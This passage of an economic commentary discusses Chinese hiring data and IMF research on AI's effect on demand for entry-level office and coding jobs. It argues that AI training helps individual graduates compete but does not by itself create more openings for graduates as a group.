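Chinese hiring data point the same way, though less clearly. Zhang Rong, Shen Lin and colleagues (2026), in *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (roughly, "From Competing with Machines to Working with Them"), report figures from a state labour research institute that tracks job advertisements in 300 cities. Demand for staff in sales, administration, finance and law, among other fields, fell by 10% to 30% in the first eight months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. A weak economy alone could cause such a fall. A recruiter at a large internet company told the reporters that firms now prefer a senior employee with AI to a larger team, and that AI is taking over the simple coding, data entry and customer replies that newcomers used to practise on.

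Research presented by Divya Kirti, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, gives some support to Wu's case for teaching AI to everyone. Liu Yang and Geng Linnan (2026) describe it in *AI时代，谁将赢得职业新优势？* (roughly, "Who Will Gain the New Career Advantages in the AI Era?"). Advertised demand for some jobs well suited to AI had fallen by about 10%, but employers had not cut those jobs directly and preferred people who could use AI to work better.

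That is a good reason for an individual graduate to take the course, but a weaker reason to expect the course to protect graduates as a group. If a firm has ten openings instead of eleven, AI skills may decide who gets them, but there are still only ten openings once every applicant has the same skills. Training could create more jobs if it makes graduates productive enough for firms to expand, or helps them start their own firms. The figures above don't show whether that will happen.
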